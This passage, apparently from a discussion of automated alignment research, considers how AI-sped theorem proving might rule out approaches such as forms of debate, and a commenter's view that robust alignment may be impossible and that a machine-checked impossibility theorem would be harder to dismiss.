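Proving theorems is one part of alignment research where AI gets feedback as good as any in AI development, and AI has probably sped it up by far more than a factor of two. For that speedup to make a decisive difference, theorists would need results that change what the slower experiments have to test. For example, a theorem showing that one form of debate can't work would spare researchers from testing it on ever larger models.

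Another commenter, Random Developer, doubts that a lasting solution to alignment exists for automated researchers to find. The commenter argues that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be an excellent assistant for building more powerful AI, but that robust alignment could be considerably harder than the hardest open problems in mathematics, or impossible. A superhuman alignment researcher might report that the kind of alignment people need doesn't exist, and Random Developer expects that people would respond by telling it to try harder.

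Even then, formal theory might help. People could easily dismiss an AI system's opinion that alignment is impossible, especially if they had money at stake. A machine-checked impossibility theorem would be harder to dismiss, because they would have to say which of its assumptions they reject.
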